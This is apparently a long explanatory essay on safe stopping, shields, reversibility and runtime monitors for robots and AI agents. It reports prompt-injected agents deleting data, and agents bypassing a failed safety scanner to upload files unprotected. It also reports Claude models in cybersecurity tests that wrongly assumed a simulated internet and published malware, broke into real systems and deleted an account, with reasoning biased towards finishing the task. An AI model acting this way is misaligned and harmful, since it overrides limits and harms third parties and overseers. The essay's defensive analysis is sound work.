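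The shield's effect on useful work depended on the model. The largest model had obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the deletions, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the shield. A medium-sized model tended to take write access before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked this and the software asked for another action, the model asked for confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. At its less random setting, the smallest model always began with a forbidden call, never completed a task and always halted.

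I don't read the 1,050 episodes mainly as a measurement of risk. The certified risk in this sandbox was already zero to two decimal places, so a single unsafe episode would have pointed to a mistake in the software or the assumptions. The episodes also used one fixed attack, and HALT was harmless because the researchers built the sandbox that way.

The fourth experiment tested the assumption that the predicates capture everything relevant. A statistical test checked whether the previous state still affected what happened next, and found no such effect in the grid or the file system. When the researchers removed the predicate for confirmation, the test detected the problem in four of seven cases, so passing it doesn't show that a set of predicates is adequate. If earlier history can shift the probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the certified risk rises by up to $T\eta/2$ over $T$ calls. With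 ten calls and $\eta=0.02$, the increase is up to ten percentage points.

### What the safe-stop assumption does

Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always halt and that halting is harmless. This is much stronger than their own summary, which is that their assumptions about harm and HALT mean only that "harm cannot be undone and stopping is always possible". If the agent can always halt harmlessly, every state that is not already unsafe is a winning state, and the agent can never get stuck like the aircraft on the taxiway.

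As with passive safety, this works partly because of how harm is defined. The unsafe states depend only on what the agent's own calls have done, so the certificate is still correct if a thief empties an account after the agent has halted.

Suppose an agent moves money in two steps, and its owner loses the money if the second step never happens. Stopping or running out of time between the steps then has to count as harm. If the second step fails for good in 2% of cases, starting the transfer carries at least a 2% risk of harm, whatever the shield permits afterwards. If another party can refuse the second step, the state between the steps is pending. The same kind of calculation can handle this, but the shield must be able to forbid HALT between the steps. Baheri and Wei's shields always permit it. A shield that permits only HALT still gets a perfect certificate, because its agent never starts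 the transfer.

### Effects that land after the stop

A safe stop also has to take effect when someone orders it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop functions of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results concern the frameworks themselves.

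Five of the frameworks can pause for a human's approval before a sensitive call. In all five, the pause held back only the call that needed approval. Another call in the same step went ahead, and had already taken effect by the time the human could reject the plan. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, this happened with all 577 calls that were in the same step as a paused call. Calls scheduled for later steps did wait.

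In each of the six frameworks, Khan also found a setup in which a tool call took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. Two versions of LangGraph could carry out a call twice, once before a pause and again on resuming.

When language models drove unmodified frameworks, an effect went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But the tasks encouraged the models to make several calls at once. On a more natural customer-service benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time and this did not happen.

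Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect has to pass through. It holds calls until the human decides, refuses calls from cancelled runs and recognises repeated ones. It blocked every violation Khan measured and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if no effect can bypass it. Designers can therefore make a software agent stop very quickly. But just as a robot cannot take back the metres it has travelled, the agent cannot hold back a payment that has already left.

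### When stopping does harm

Lawyers have the same difficulty with the word "safe". The EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. Perez starts with escalators. Anyone may press the stop button, and doing so is generally safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. A process plant must be shut down in the right sequence, and stopping a train affects the rest of the network. Stopping a software agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

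The two-step transfer is a real problem for agents that trade on cryptocurrency ledgers, where nobody can reverse a confirmed transaction. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a plan to swap one currency for another and then move the proceeds to a different ledger. If the agent stops after the swap, the owner is left with the wrong asset on the wrong ledger. In another case, an exchange offered a supposedly indivisible operation to cancel an order and replace it. When the exchange rejected the new order, it still cancelled the old one, leaving the user with no order.

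Monitoring is different because the harm comes from missing alerts after the agent stops. Perez mentions agents that watch a patient through a wearable sensor. If such an agent halts and the nurses believe it is still running, they may not notice that the patient has stopped breathing.

An agent can also leave behind commitments that others rely on. If it has confirmed a meeting or accepted a supplier's offer, other people will act on that after it has stopped. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that such commitments often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes.

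*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent's saved instructions and changed settings may affect other programs after it has stopped, and that stopping it could trigger further activity. If the records of what the agent started are incomplete, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

Hostile people can exploit all of this. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A shield does not remove the problem. In Baheri and Wei's tests with language models, the software halted the agent after four forbidden proposals in a row. Someone who can plant text that provokes such proposals may be able to choose when the agent halts, for instance between the two steps of a transfer, much as someone might make a passively safe robot stop on a level crossing.

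### Which actions can an agent undo?

If an agent could undo everything it had done, it could always return to a harmless state before stopping. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how well someone can recover from them, and applies the scheme to 536 tools that agents can use through a common interface.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
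| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A known further action makes up for the change at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can undo the action or make up for it | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in the last class. These labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 labels with the help of an AI system, he agreed with 75 and chose a worse class for 67.

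An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone saved that state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, it may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read.

Even with a backup, recovery can damage other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the recovery procedure restored the saved copy, erasing the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's changes, and left the file alone if both had edited the same line. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original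 state would have found nothing wrong. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to reverse each action before an agent takes it, much as a passively safe robot checks its braking manoeuvre before it moves. The software searches hand-written rules for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed call, and scores the sequence by its weakest step. It blocks the call if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It does not test whether the sequence would work.

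They tested this with six language models in three simulated customer-service settings. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop setting, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24, and the software often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to. In another airline test, a version that blocked nearly every change did at least as well as the full version, so the search for recovery sequences may have added nothing. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

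I think the lesson from the robots is that each of an agent's actions must leave a harmless way to finish, but need not be reversible. A passively safe robot may make a movement it can't undo, as long as it can come to rest afterwards. An agent may likewise send an irreversible payment that its owner wants and then stop safely.

### Building in a safe stop

Designers can delay effects until the whole plan is ready. *Atomix* (2026) describes an agent that books a trip by holding a refundable flight, reserving a hotel with a cancellation fee and sending a confirmation email. The agent can release the flight and pay to cancel the hotel, but it cannot recall the email. Atomix therefore separates running a tool from making its effect final. *Cordon* (2026) similarly holds back effects on the outside world until the software has checked them against the user's intent, the agent's authority and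 the rules. If the agent stops before the effects are released, outsiders see nothing, but after that the only options are compensation and record-keeping.

Yin's system guarantees that each request for a single ledger transaction either has no effect or has exactly the effect shown in a preview, and only once. The software releases the signing key only after someone confirms the preview, and it checks the real balance before signing. It then looks for the transaction for up to 12 seconds, and reports an unclear outcome as uncertain instead of failed. Before retrying, the agent must check that the first attempt did not go through.

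Yin added the last rule after an expensive mistake. In April 2026, an agent was supposed to swap 200 USDT, a token tied to the dollar, for bitcoin. The wallet software wrongly reported a failure, the agent tried again, and both swaps went through. Stopping after the false report would have prevented the second swap, but the owner would still have believed the first had failed.

In a test with 60 difficult prompts, agents based on Claude behaved as intended in 81.7% of cases with the safeguards and 10.2% without. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the figures were closer, at 60.0% and 56.7%, because that model usually declined to act even without the safeguards. The test without safeguards recorded only the model's first response, so it does not show how often money would have been lost. Yin also reports 108 real operations, but with no comparison group.

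The guarantee covers only single transactions. For a longer plan, Yin can show only that the completed steps come in the right order and that none happens twice. The plan can still end between the swap and the transfer. A designer can avoid this only if the other parties offer a way to hold the steps and release them together, or if the owner would accept every intermediate result.

### Carrying on when a safeguard fails

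Some agents can stop safely but do not. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a protective service fails, such as one that scans files before an upload. An attacker might cause the failure without touching the agent, for instance by using up a shared quota. The agent can then stop, but it may instead look for another route and upload the file unscanned.

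In the experiments, seven language models worked as agents on tasks with files, uploads and databases. When the protective service was made to fail, the agents dropped a required protection in 41 of 249 runs. When the failures came at random points, they did so in 9 of 247. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed its task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. In 68 runs of further tests, agents continued with unprotected operations even though a verification tool had correctly reported to them that the protection was missing.

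Their defence, ARGUS, checks the required protections immediately before each sensitive operation, whichever route the agent has taken. The researchers observed no loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs with this check, compared with 97 cases in 288 runs without it. But blocking alone often left the task unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when the software also explained how to restore the protection. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. If no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues consider stopping correct. Stopping is right for an upload that can wait, but their view again assumes that waiting does no harm.

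### Which tasks have a safe stop

An agent can usually stop safely while searching, reading, calculating, drafting, or editing a copy that nobody else uses. If it halts, its owner loses some work or time, and a human can continue from there. For these tasks, Baheri and Wei's assumption is reasonable, and their certificate means what it appears to mean.

Many other tasks can have a safe way to stop if designers provide it before the agent starts. Bookings can begin as holds that expire automatically, and changes to shared files can wait in a separate version. An agent can leave the irreversible step until last, so that it never has to stop between two irreversible steps. For monitoring, a second system can raise an alarm as soon as the agent goes silent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that contracts should reduce an agent's powers instead of ending them where full termination would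 cause significant loss, and that the parties should agree on the procedure in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks for steps between slowing an agent and terminating it, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. These measures depend on other parties, such as the airline that has to honour the hold and the person who has to answer the alarm.

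A task has no safe stop if inactivity causes harm and nobody can take over in time. This is true for an agent controlling a chemical process in the middle of a reaction, and for one that is the only defence against an intruder already inside a network. It is also true for an agent between two irreversible steps when the first is harmful without the second and the other parties offer no hold. Like an aircraft in flight, these agents cannot become safe by shutting down, and their last chance to stop safely may be before they start. Their designers must either guarantee that the agent can continue until stopping is harmless or accept a stated risk that it cannot.

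## Can assumptions about other actors be relied on?

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions about others, such as a top speed or a limit on how hard they brake. Designers can compare these assumptions with how ordinary people behave. But distracted people sometimes break them by accident, and hostile people have a reason to look for ways to break them.

### What each view assumes

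The five views differ in how much designers must assume about other actors before they can work out what the agent may do. The table starts with the view that requires designers to assume the least.

| View | Assumption about others | If someone careless breaks it | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never missing a chance to prevent harm | A complete list of what they could do | The agent may discard the option that would have worked | Force harm from any pending state without breaking the assumption |
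| Passive safety | Their top speed during the seconds the robot needs to stop | A runner may collide with a robot that is still moving | Cause that collision on purpose, or make the robot stop in a bad place |
| Safety against everything others can do | All their physical limits, for as long as the agent operates | The agent may leave its winning states, though careless people seldom exceed physical limits | Bring a faster vehicle or an extra pursuer, so that no winning states remain |
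| Freedom from fault | That they follow rules of conduct | A crash, unless the agent can evade it | Time the crash so that the agent cannot evade it |
| A bound on risk | How often they do each thing | More harm than the designers calculated | Choose the situation in which the agent is most likely to fail |

An agent can keep a promise to avoid fault or to make its best effort no matter what others do, but others can still cause the harm that people hoped the promise would prevent.

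The biggest step in the table is from physical limits to rules of conduct. Nobody can run at 15 m/s, but a driver can easily brake harder than the assumed limit. In the earlier RSS example, the follower's distance of 56.5 metres is calculated for a front car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the follower hits it at about 23 km/h.

Frequencies are harder still to rely on, because they depend partly on the agent's own behaviour. Pedestrians who have learned how a machine behaves may treat it differently from how they treat a human driver. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, point out that a strategy designed for expected behaviour guarantees nothing if others behave differently. The paper proposes strategies that guarantee a minimum result whatever others do and, within that limit, do as well as possible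 against the expected behaviour. A robot could apply this by always staying passively safe and choosing the passively safe route with the lowest estimated risk.

### Keeping a promise by making others break theirs

Many specifications have the form "if the others behave, harm is avoided". Let $E$ stand for the others' good behaviour and $\varphi$ for the absence of harm. In logic,

$$E \rightarrow \varphi \quad\text{means the same as}\quad \neg E \ \text{or}\ \varphi .$$

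An agent can therefore also meet the specification by making the others misbehave, like the football coach who injures a player.

Bloem and colleagues give an abstract example that can be pictured as a factory gate. Lorry drivers press a button to ask for the gate to open. The specification assumes that they will never stop making requests and that nobody will press again before the gate has opened. If both assumptions hold, the controller must open the gate one step after each request. But if the controller never opens the gate, the drivers must either press again too soon or stop asking after the first request. Either choice breaks an assumption, so the controller meets its specification without letting anyone in.

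The same loophole matters when others break the assumption by accident. In another of their examples, a flight control system has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 100th plane arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, and the system may stop serving planes altogether.

Bloem and colleagues compare specifications by how they score the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

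| Outcome | Plain "if" specification | Error-resilient version | Cooperative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others behave, agent succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Others misbehave, agent succeeds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Others misbehave, agent fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Others behave, agent fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A controller that keeps the gate closed fully satisfies the plain specification. The error-resilient version favors a controller that opens the gate even after a driver has pressed twice. The cooperative version also favors helping the drivers behave as the specification assumes.

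One of several methods for putting these preferences into practice requires the agent to keep its safety promises for at least as long as the others keep theirs. This rules out the closed gate, because the controller would fail before any driver did. But if the gate only has to open *eventually*, the controller is never late at any particular moment, so the method no longer rules out keeping the gate closed.

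Other methods deal with accidental violations. A *k-resilient* system tolerates up to $k$ violations between periods of good behaviour that are long enough for it to recover. Robust synthesis aims to ensure that small violations cause only small failures. For example, the flight control system might respond a little more slowly when there is an extra plane. Most of these methods still plan for the worst case, so the system may do less than it could when others are helpful.

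In a third approach, the controller compares what the others do with a strategy that would defeat it. If the two match, it alerts a human operator some steps before a possible failure. This avoids alarms when others could cause harm but are not acting in the way needed to cause it. The approach requires an operator who can respond in time.

In *assume-guarantee synthesis*, designers build two components together so that each still works if the other is replaced by any version that meets its own specification. Bloem and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they survey meets all four of their goals: being correct, doing as well as possible after a violation, not giving up in pending states, and cooperating.

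Designers can also test the assumption itself by asking whether the others could keep to it whatever the agent did. The lorry drivers could not, since the controller can always leave them waiting. If an assumption passes this test, no agent can force the others to break it, but an agent may still provoke them into doing so. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow-moving robot can always stay patient, so the assumption that drivers will be patient passes the test, but some drivers will overtake dangerously.

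### Assuming that others pursue their own goals

Instead of assuming that others follow rules, designers can assume that they don't act against their own interests. In Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, each player has a goal, and the designers assume that nobody uses a strategy that another strategy beats for that player's goal. The agent needs an admissible strategy $\sigma$ that succeeds against every admissible strategy of the others:

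$$\exists\, \sigma \in \text{Adm}_{\text{agent}}\ \ \forall\, \tau \in \text{Adm}_{\text{others}}:\quad \text{the play of } \sigma \text{ against } \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi .$$

A five-state game from *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* shows the difference. It can be read as a game between a robot that wants to keep delivering parcels and a worker who wants to keep loading them. The robot can drive to the loading bay or into a dead end. At the bay, the worker can load a parcel or leave the robot waiting forever.

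The robot has no winning strategy, because the worker might never load anything. The robot can satisfy the specification "if the worker achieves their goal, the robot delivers" by choosing the dead end, where the worker cannot achieve their goal. The assume-admissible rule excludes the dead end because going to the bay dominates it. It also excludes waiting forever as a strategy for the worker, since loading achieves the worker's goal and waiting does not. The robot can therefore go to the bay and count on being loaded.

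If every player follows such a strategy, all of them achieve their goals without having to agree on a plan. Brenguier and colleagues illustrate this with a scheduler that shares out a computer's time and a device driver that requests it. Several rival methods allow a solution in which the two programs repeat one exact sequence of requests and, after any deviation, sabotage each other forever. That makes little sense for programs written by different people. With assume-admissible strategies, each side can choose independently from its own set, and every combination works.

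The method replaces an assumption about what others do with one about what they want, and designers may be wrong about what others want. A worker who forgets about the robot also uses a beaten strategy without meaning to. The assumption makes matters worse when the other actor is an adversary. If the players take turns, the agent is in a pending state, and the adversary's goal is to cause harm, then the adversary has a winning strategy. Its admissible strategies are exactly the winning ones, so assuming that it plays admissibly means assuming that harm is certain.

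### When everyone knows the car will stop

People can also exploit a guarantee without breaking its assumptions. Scientific American describes transport planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball's argument about "crosswalk chicken". Pedestrians wait for human drivers partly because a driver may be distracted or refuse to stop. If they are sure that a self-driving car will yield, they can step out even when they don't have right of way. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models such encounters as games and suggests that cities may need new traffic rules.

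A simplified game with one decision shows why certainty matters. Suppose waiting costs a pedestrian $T$ seconds, and the pedestrian regards a collision as being as bad as losing $C$ seconds. If the car refuses to yield with probability $q$, a pedestrian who walks on expects to lose $qC$, so waiting is better only if

$$q > \frac{T}{C}.$$

With $T=3$ and $C=1{,}000$, pedestrians have a reason to wait if the car refuses to yield in slightly more than 0.3% of encounters, but not if it always yields, because $q$ is then zero.

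*Sequential Chicken* extends this to a series of decisions. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point, and on each turn both choose at once whether to advance one square or two. If they have $y$ and $x$ squares left, the value of their position is the value of a small game over the four positions that could come next:

$$v_{y,x} = \text{value}\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

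The model assumes that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Each side's chance of slowing down rises as they get closer, but stays below 100% until one of them yields.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the pedestrians had to take very small steps, and a person on board could cut the power. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the 572 recorded moments of conflict. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary streets, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushed the results towards an even split.

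The model matched pedestrians' growing tendency to yield as they approached, but only if it treated a collision as being as bad as losing about three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be as bad as losing millions of seconds. The vehicle was too slow to be much of a threat, and the pedestrians knew that someone could stop it. In three cases the operator on board had to make an emergency stop. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

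A car that uses the model to discourage pedestrians has to accept a small chance of hitting one, so it cannot guarantee that it will never drive into anyone. Soni and Fox mention that frequent small discomforts might replace the rare collision as a deterrent, because people dislike a vehicle coming very close. This could be compatible with passive safety. Ignoring reaction time, a car moving at 0.2 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s² can approach within 30 centimetres of someone who walks at up to 1.4 m/s and still be sure of stopping before contact.

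Interviews suggest that people exploit cautious cars, but that many are more careful around them. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate. Ten mentioned taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting in or stepping out in front. One said, "If you try to bluff them, you can make them stop". A cyclist described slowing down in front of a car until it stopped. But 19 mentioned being more cautious around driverless cars, and 17 mentioned letting them pass first. These are counts of people who raised a topic, so they don't show how often anyone does these things.

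Manufacturers can change how much their cars give way. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars, once the most polite drivers on the road, have become more assertive.

Cautious robots also freeze in crowds where nobody wants to exploit them. *Frozone* (2020) notes that above a certain density, robots can hardly avoid freezing unless people cooperate. The planner in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) forecasts the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming that everyone helps to avoid collisions. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) warns that planners that need precise predictions of pedestrians may perform badly when people don't comply. A robot that counts on people making room can keep moving, but it needs a fallback,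 such as passive safety, for when they don't.

### Stopping an agent on purpose

If a software agent halts whenever it meets something suspicious, anyone who can show it something suspicious can halt it. The safety guarantee still holds, but the agent does no useful work.

The attacker may need very little effort. If each stop takes a person five minutes to review, a hundred planted messages a day would take up more than eight hours of staff time. The reviewers might start approving requests without reading them, and the stop would no longer protect anyone.

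Published evidence of such attacks on software agents consists mostly of single cases, such as the agent described earlier that shut itself down for a stranger who used its owner's name. There is better evidence that text alone can trigger a stop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran its cybersecurity classifiers on records of three tests that had gone wrong. The classifiers raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while processing the instructions. A single alarm is enough to end a session. These alarms were correct because the instructions described a hacking exercise, but an attacker might hide similar text in a document an agent has only been asked to summarise.

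Designers can limit the damage by having an agent stop only part of its work when something raises an alarm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode that blocks a single action and lets the agent try another. It asks the user only after three blocked actions in a row. An agent could also set aside the document that caused the alarm and continue with the rest of its task. This reduces what an attacker gains from each message, but it helps only if the rest of the task is safe to do without that document.

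### A simulation connected to the real world

An assumption can also fail without an adversary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident.

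| Model | What it treated as true | What followed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines were targets for other contestants | It broke into unrelated systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
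| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional one was part of the exercise | It downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | It took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

The engineers relied on isolation too. They ran the models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, which was safe only if the models couldn't reach anything outside the test. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search.

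If an agent assumes that everything around it is simulated, then under that assumption no action can hurt a real person or company. The set of harmful states is empty, and every strategy counts as winning. If the assumption is false, it removes all protection, whereas a robot that slightly underestimates people's top speed loses only some of its safety margin.

The models also saw evidence against their assumption that they were in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly made that judgment for about 1% of them. In July, Anthropic called the models' belief in a simulation arguably reasonable, but in September it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

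Anthropic then replayed parts of the tests with changed information. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 mention this possibility more often but did not significantly change its actions. When one line of output explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original method of publishing the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so evidence about permission mattered more. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator prohibited it.

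Stopping was not always possible either. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the task impossible. It tried to end the task with the command provided, but the command did not work because the test software was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. In replays of another incident, Anthropic gave the internal research model an explicit way to end the task without penalty, and the model always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone. Baheri and Wei's certificate assumes that an agent can always halt, so it would not have covered the early Opus 4.6.

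## Can the property be checked and enforced?

Suppose a company wants its payment agent never to send any recipient more than $1,000 a day. Its engineers can try to *prove* that the agent never will by analysing its program before it runs. They can *monitor* the agent by adding up its payments to each recipient and raising an alarm when a day's total passes the limit. Or they can *enforce* the limit by checking each payment before it is sent and blocking any that would push the recipient's total for the day over $1,000.

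A proof covers every run of a model, but the real agent may behave differently from the model. A monitor watches the real agent, though it may not raise an alarm until after the agent has spent the money. Enforcement prevents the violation if blocking the agent's own actions is enough to do so. Blocking isn't enough if the company also wants every supplier to deliver what it has paid for. The company can detect a missing delivery, but blocking the agent after it has paid won't make the supplier deliver.

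### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that comes later can repair it. If $P$ is the set of permitted runs, $\sigma_{\leq i}$ the first $i$ steps of run $\sigma$, and $\tau$ any continuation, then

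$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \ \forall \tau:\quad \sigma_{\leq i}\,\tau \notin P .$$

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and terminate the program if it then tries to send a message.

A monitor cannot guarantee that a customer who pays will eventually receive a service, because at every step the seller could still provide it later. It also cannot exactly enforce a policy that no secret leaks, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending, but this also blocks harmless messages.

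In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged. They proved that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others, and they model such monitors as *edit automata*. For example, if every payment needs a confirmation, an edit automaton can hold back each payment until the program confirms it, then release both. Atomix and Cordon delay an agent's effects in much the same way. The method fails if the agent needs the result of the payment before it can confirm.

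### Actions that a monitor cannot block

Monitors cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor terminates the program. It can enforce a maximum number of program steps, because a terminated program takes no more steps.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general condition. It divides actions into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe. A policy is enforceable only if every permitted sequence of actions stays permitted whatever unblockable actions come next. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block logins even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce a rule that the system must answer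 every request within three minutes, because it can observe the deadline passing but can't block it.

When an agent shares the world with others, all of their actions are unblockable. "No collision" fails the condition whenever someone else can make the last move towards a crash. "Never leave the winning states" meets it, because other people's or agents' actions can't take the agent out of those states. The distance rule for passive safety also meets it, since it restricts only the robot's own decisions. Designers therefore enforce a stricter property than the one people care about. This makes enforcement less transparent, because the robot will sometimes brake for a pedestrian who would have stepped aside.

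### Checking that the model still fits

A proof about a model cannot show that the model is realistic. Mitsch and colleagues therefore add runtime checks to their proofs of passive safety, using a method called ModelPlex. The monitor compares measurements from two successive moments and tests whether the model could have produced the change. For the passively safe robot, it checks that

- no obstacle is moving faster than the assumed top speed $V$;
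- the controller is keeping to its maximum reaction time $\varepsilon$;
- the new command is one the model allows, which means braking, staying stopped, or accelerating within the robot's limits when the distance is large enough.

The model contains open choices and differential equations, so a robot cannot simply run it for comparison. A theorem prover converts it into arithmetic formulas that a computer can check quickly, and proves the conversion correct.

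If a check fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action, such as stopping. This works well against a faulty controller, because the monitor can reject a bad command before the robot carries it out. A wrong assumption about other people is harder to recover from, because the monitor can detect it only once somebody has broken it. The robot in the earlier example drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and keeps 4 metres from people, because it assumes that they move at no more than 1 m/s. If someone 4 metres away suddenly runs towards it at 2 m/s, they will collide after 1.2 seconds even if the robot brakes at once, and it will still be moving at 0.8 m/s. If the runner starts more than 6 metres away, the robot can stop before they meet. For the monitor to help in such cases, designers must therefore leave more distance than the proof requires.

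Software agents could use such checks too. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the engineers assumed the models had no internet access, and a monitor could have ended a test as soon as a public server replied.

### Gates for language-model agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to gates that check an agent's tool calls. Classical theory assumes a monitor can tell for certain whether an action breaks the policy, but a gate for a language-model agent often relies on another model's judgement. The agent's actions may also be irreversible and can specify any recipient or amount, and text written by strangers can influence what the agent proposes. Ray handles these complications in separate theorems, none of which covers them all.

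The running example is an assistant that sends emails and money. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, must keep each recipient's daily payments under a limit, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Software can check the limit and the revocation exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes.

When every check is exact, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise every permitted history. An edit automaton can enforce more policies than this. A gate that must decide on a payment immediately cannot ensure that a confirmation follows. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a run that would have obeyed the policy.

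Engineers also want to analyse the rules, for instance to find out whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this question if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and can trigger a rule at zero. A program can always answer it if, among other restrictions, the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Spending limits and revoked access meet these restrictions.

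If the judge is fallible, setting a gate to miss fewer violations makes it block more harmless actions. Designers can limit the misses with conformal calibration, the method behind the shields for imperfect perception. If a task has up to $H$ actions and designers accept a probability $\delta$ of a violation, they set the judge to miss at most $\delta/H$ of violations. For 20 actions and a limit of 5%, the judge can miss at most 0.25% of violations, and certifying that rate takes at least 399 example violations.

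This limit holds only if new violations resemble the examples. Suppose an attacker can alter the text that the judge reads about an action, and can thereby raise the miss rate by up to $\bar\eta$. The bound then becomes

$$\Pr(\text{violation during the task}) \ \leq\ \min\{1,\ \delta + H\bar\eta\}.$$

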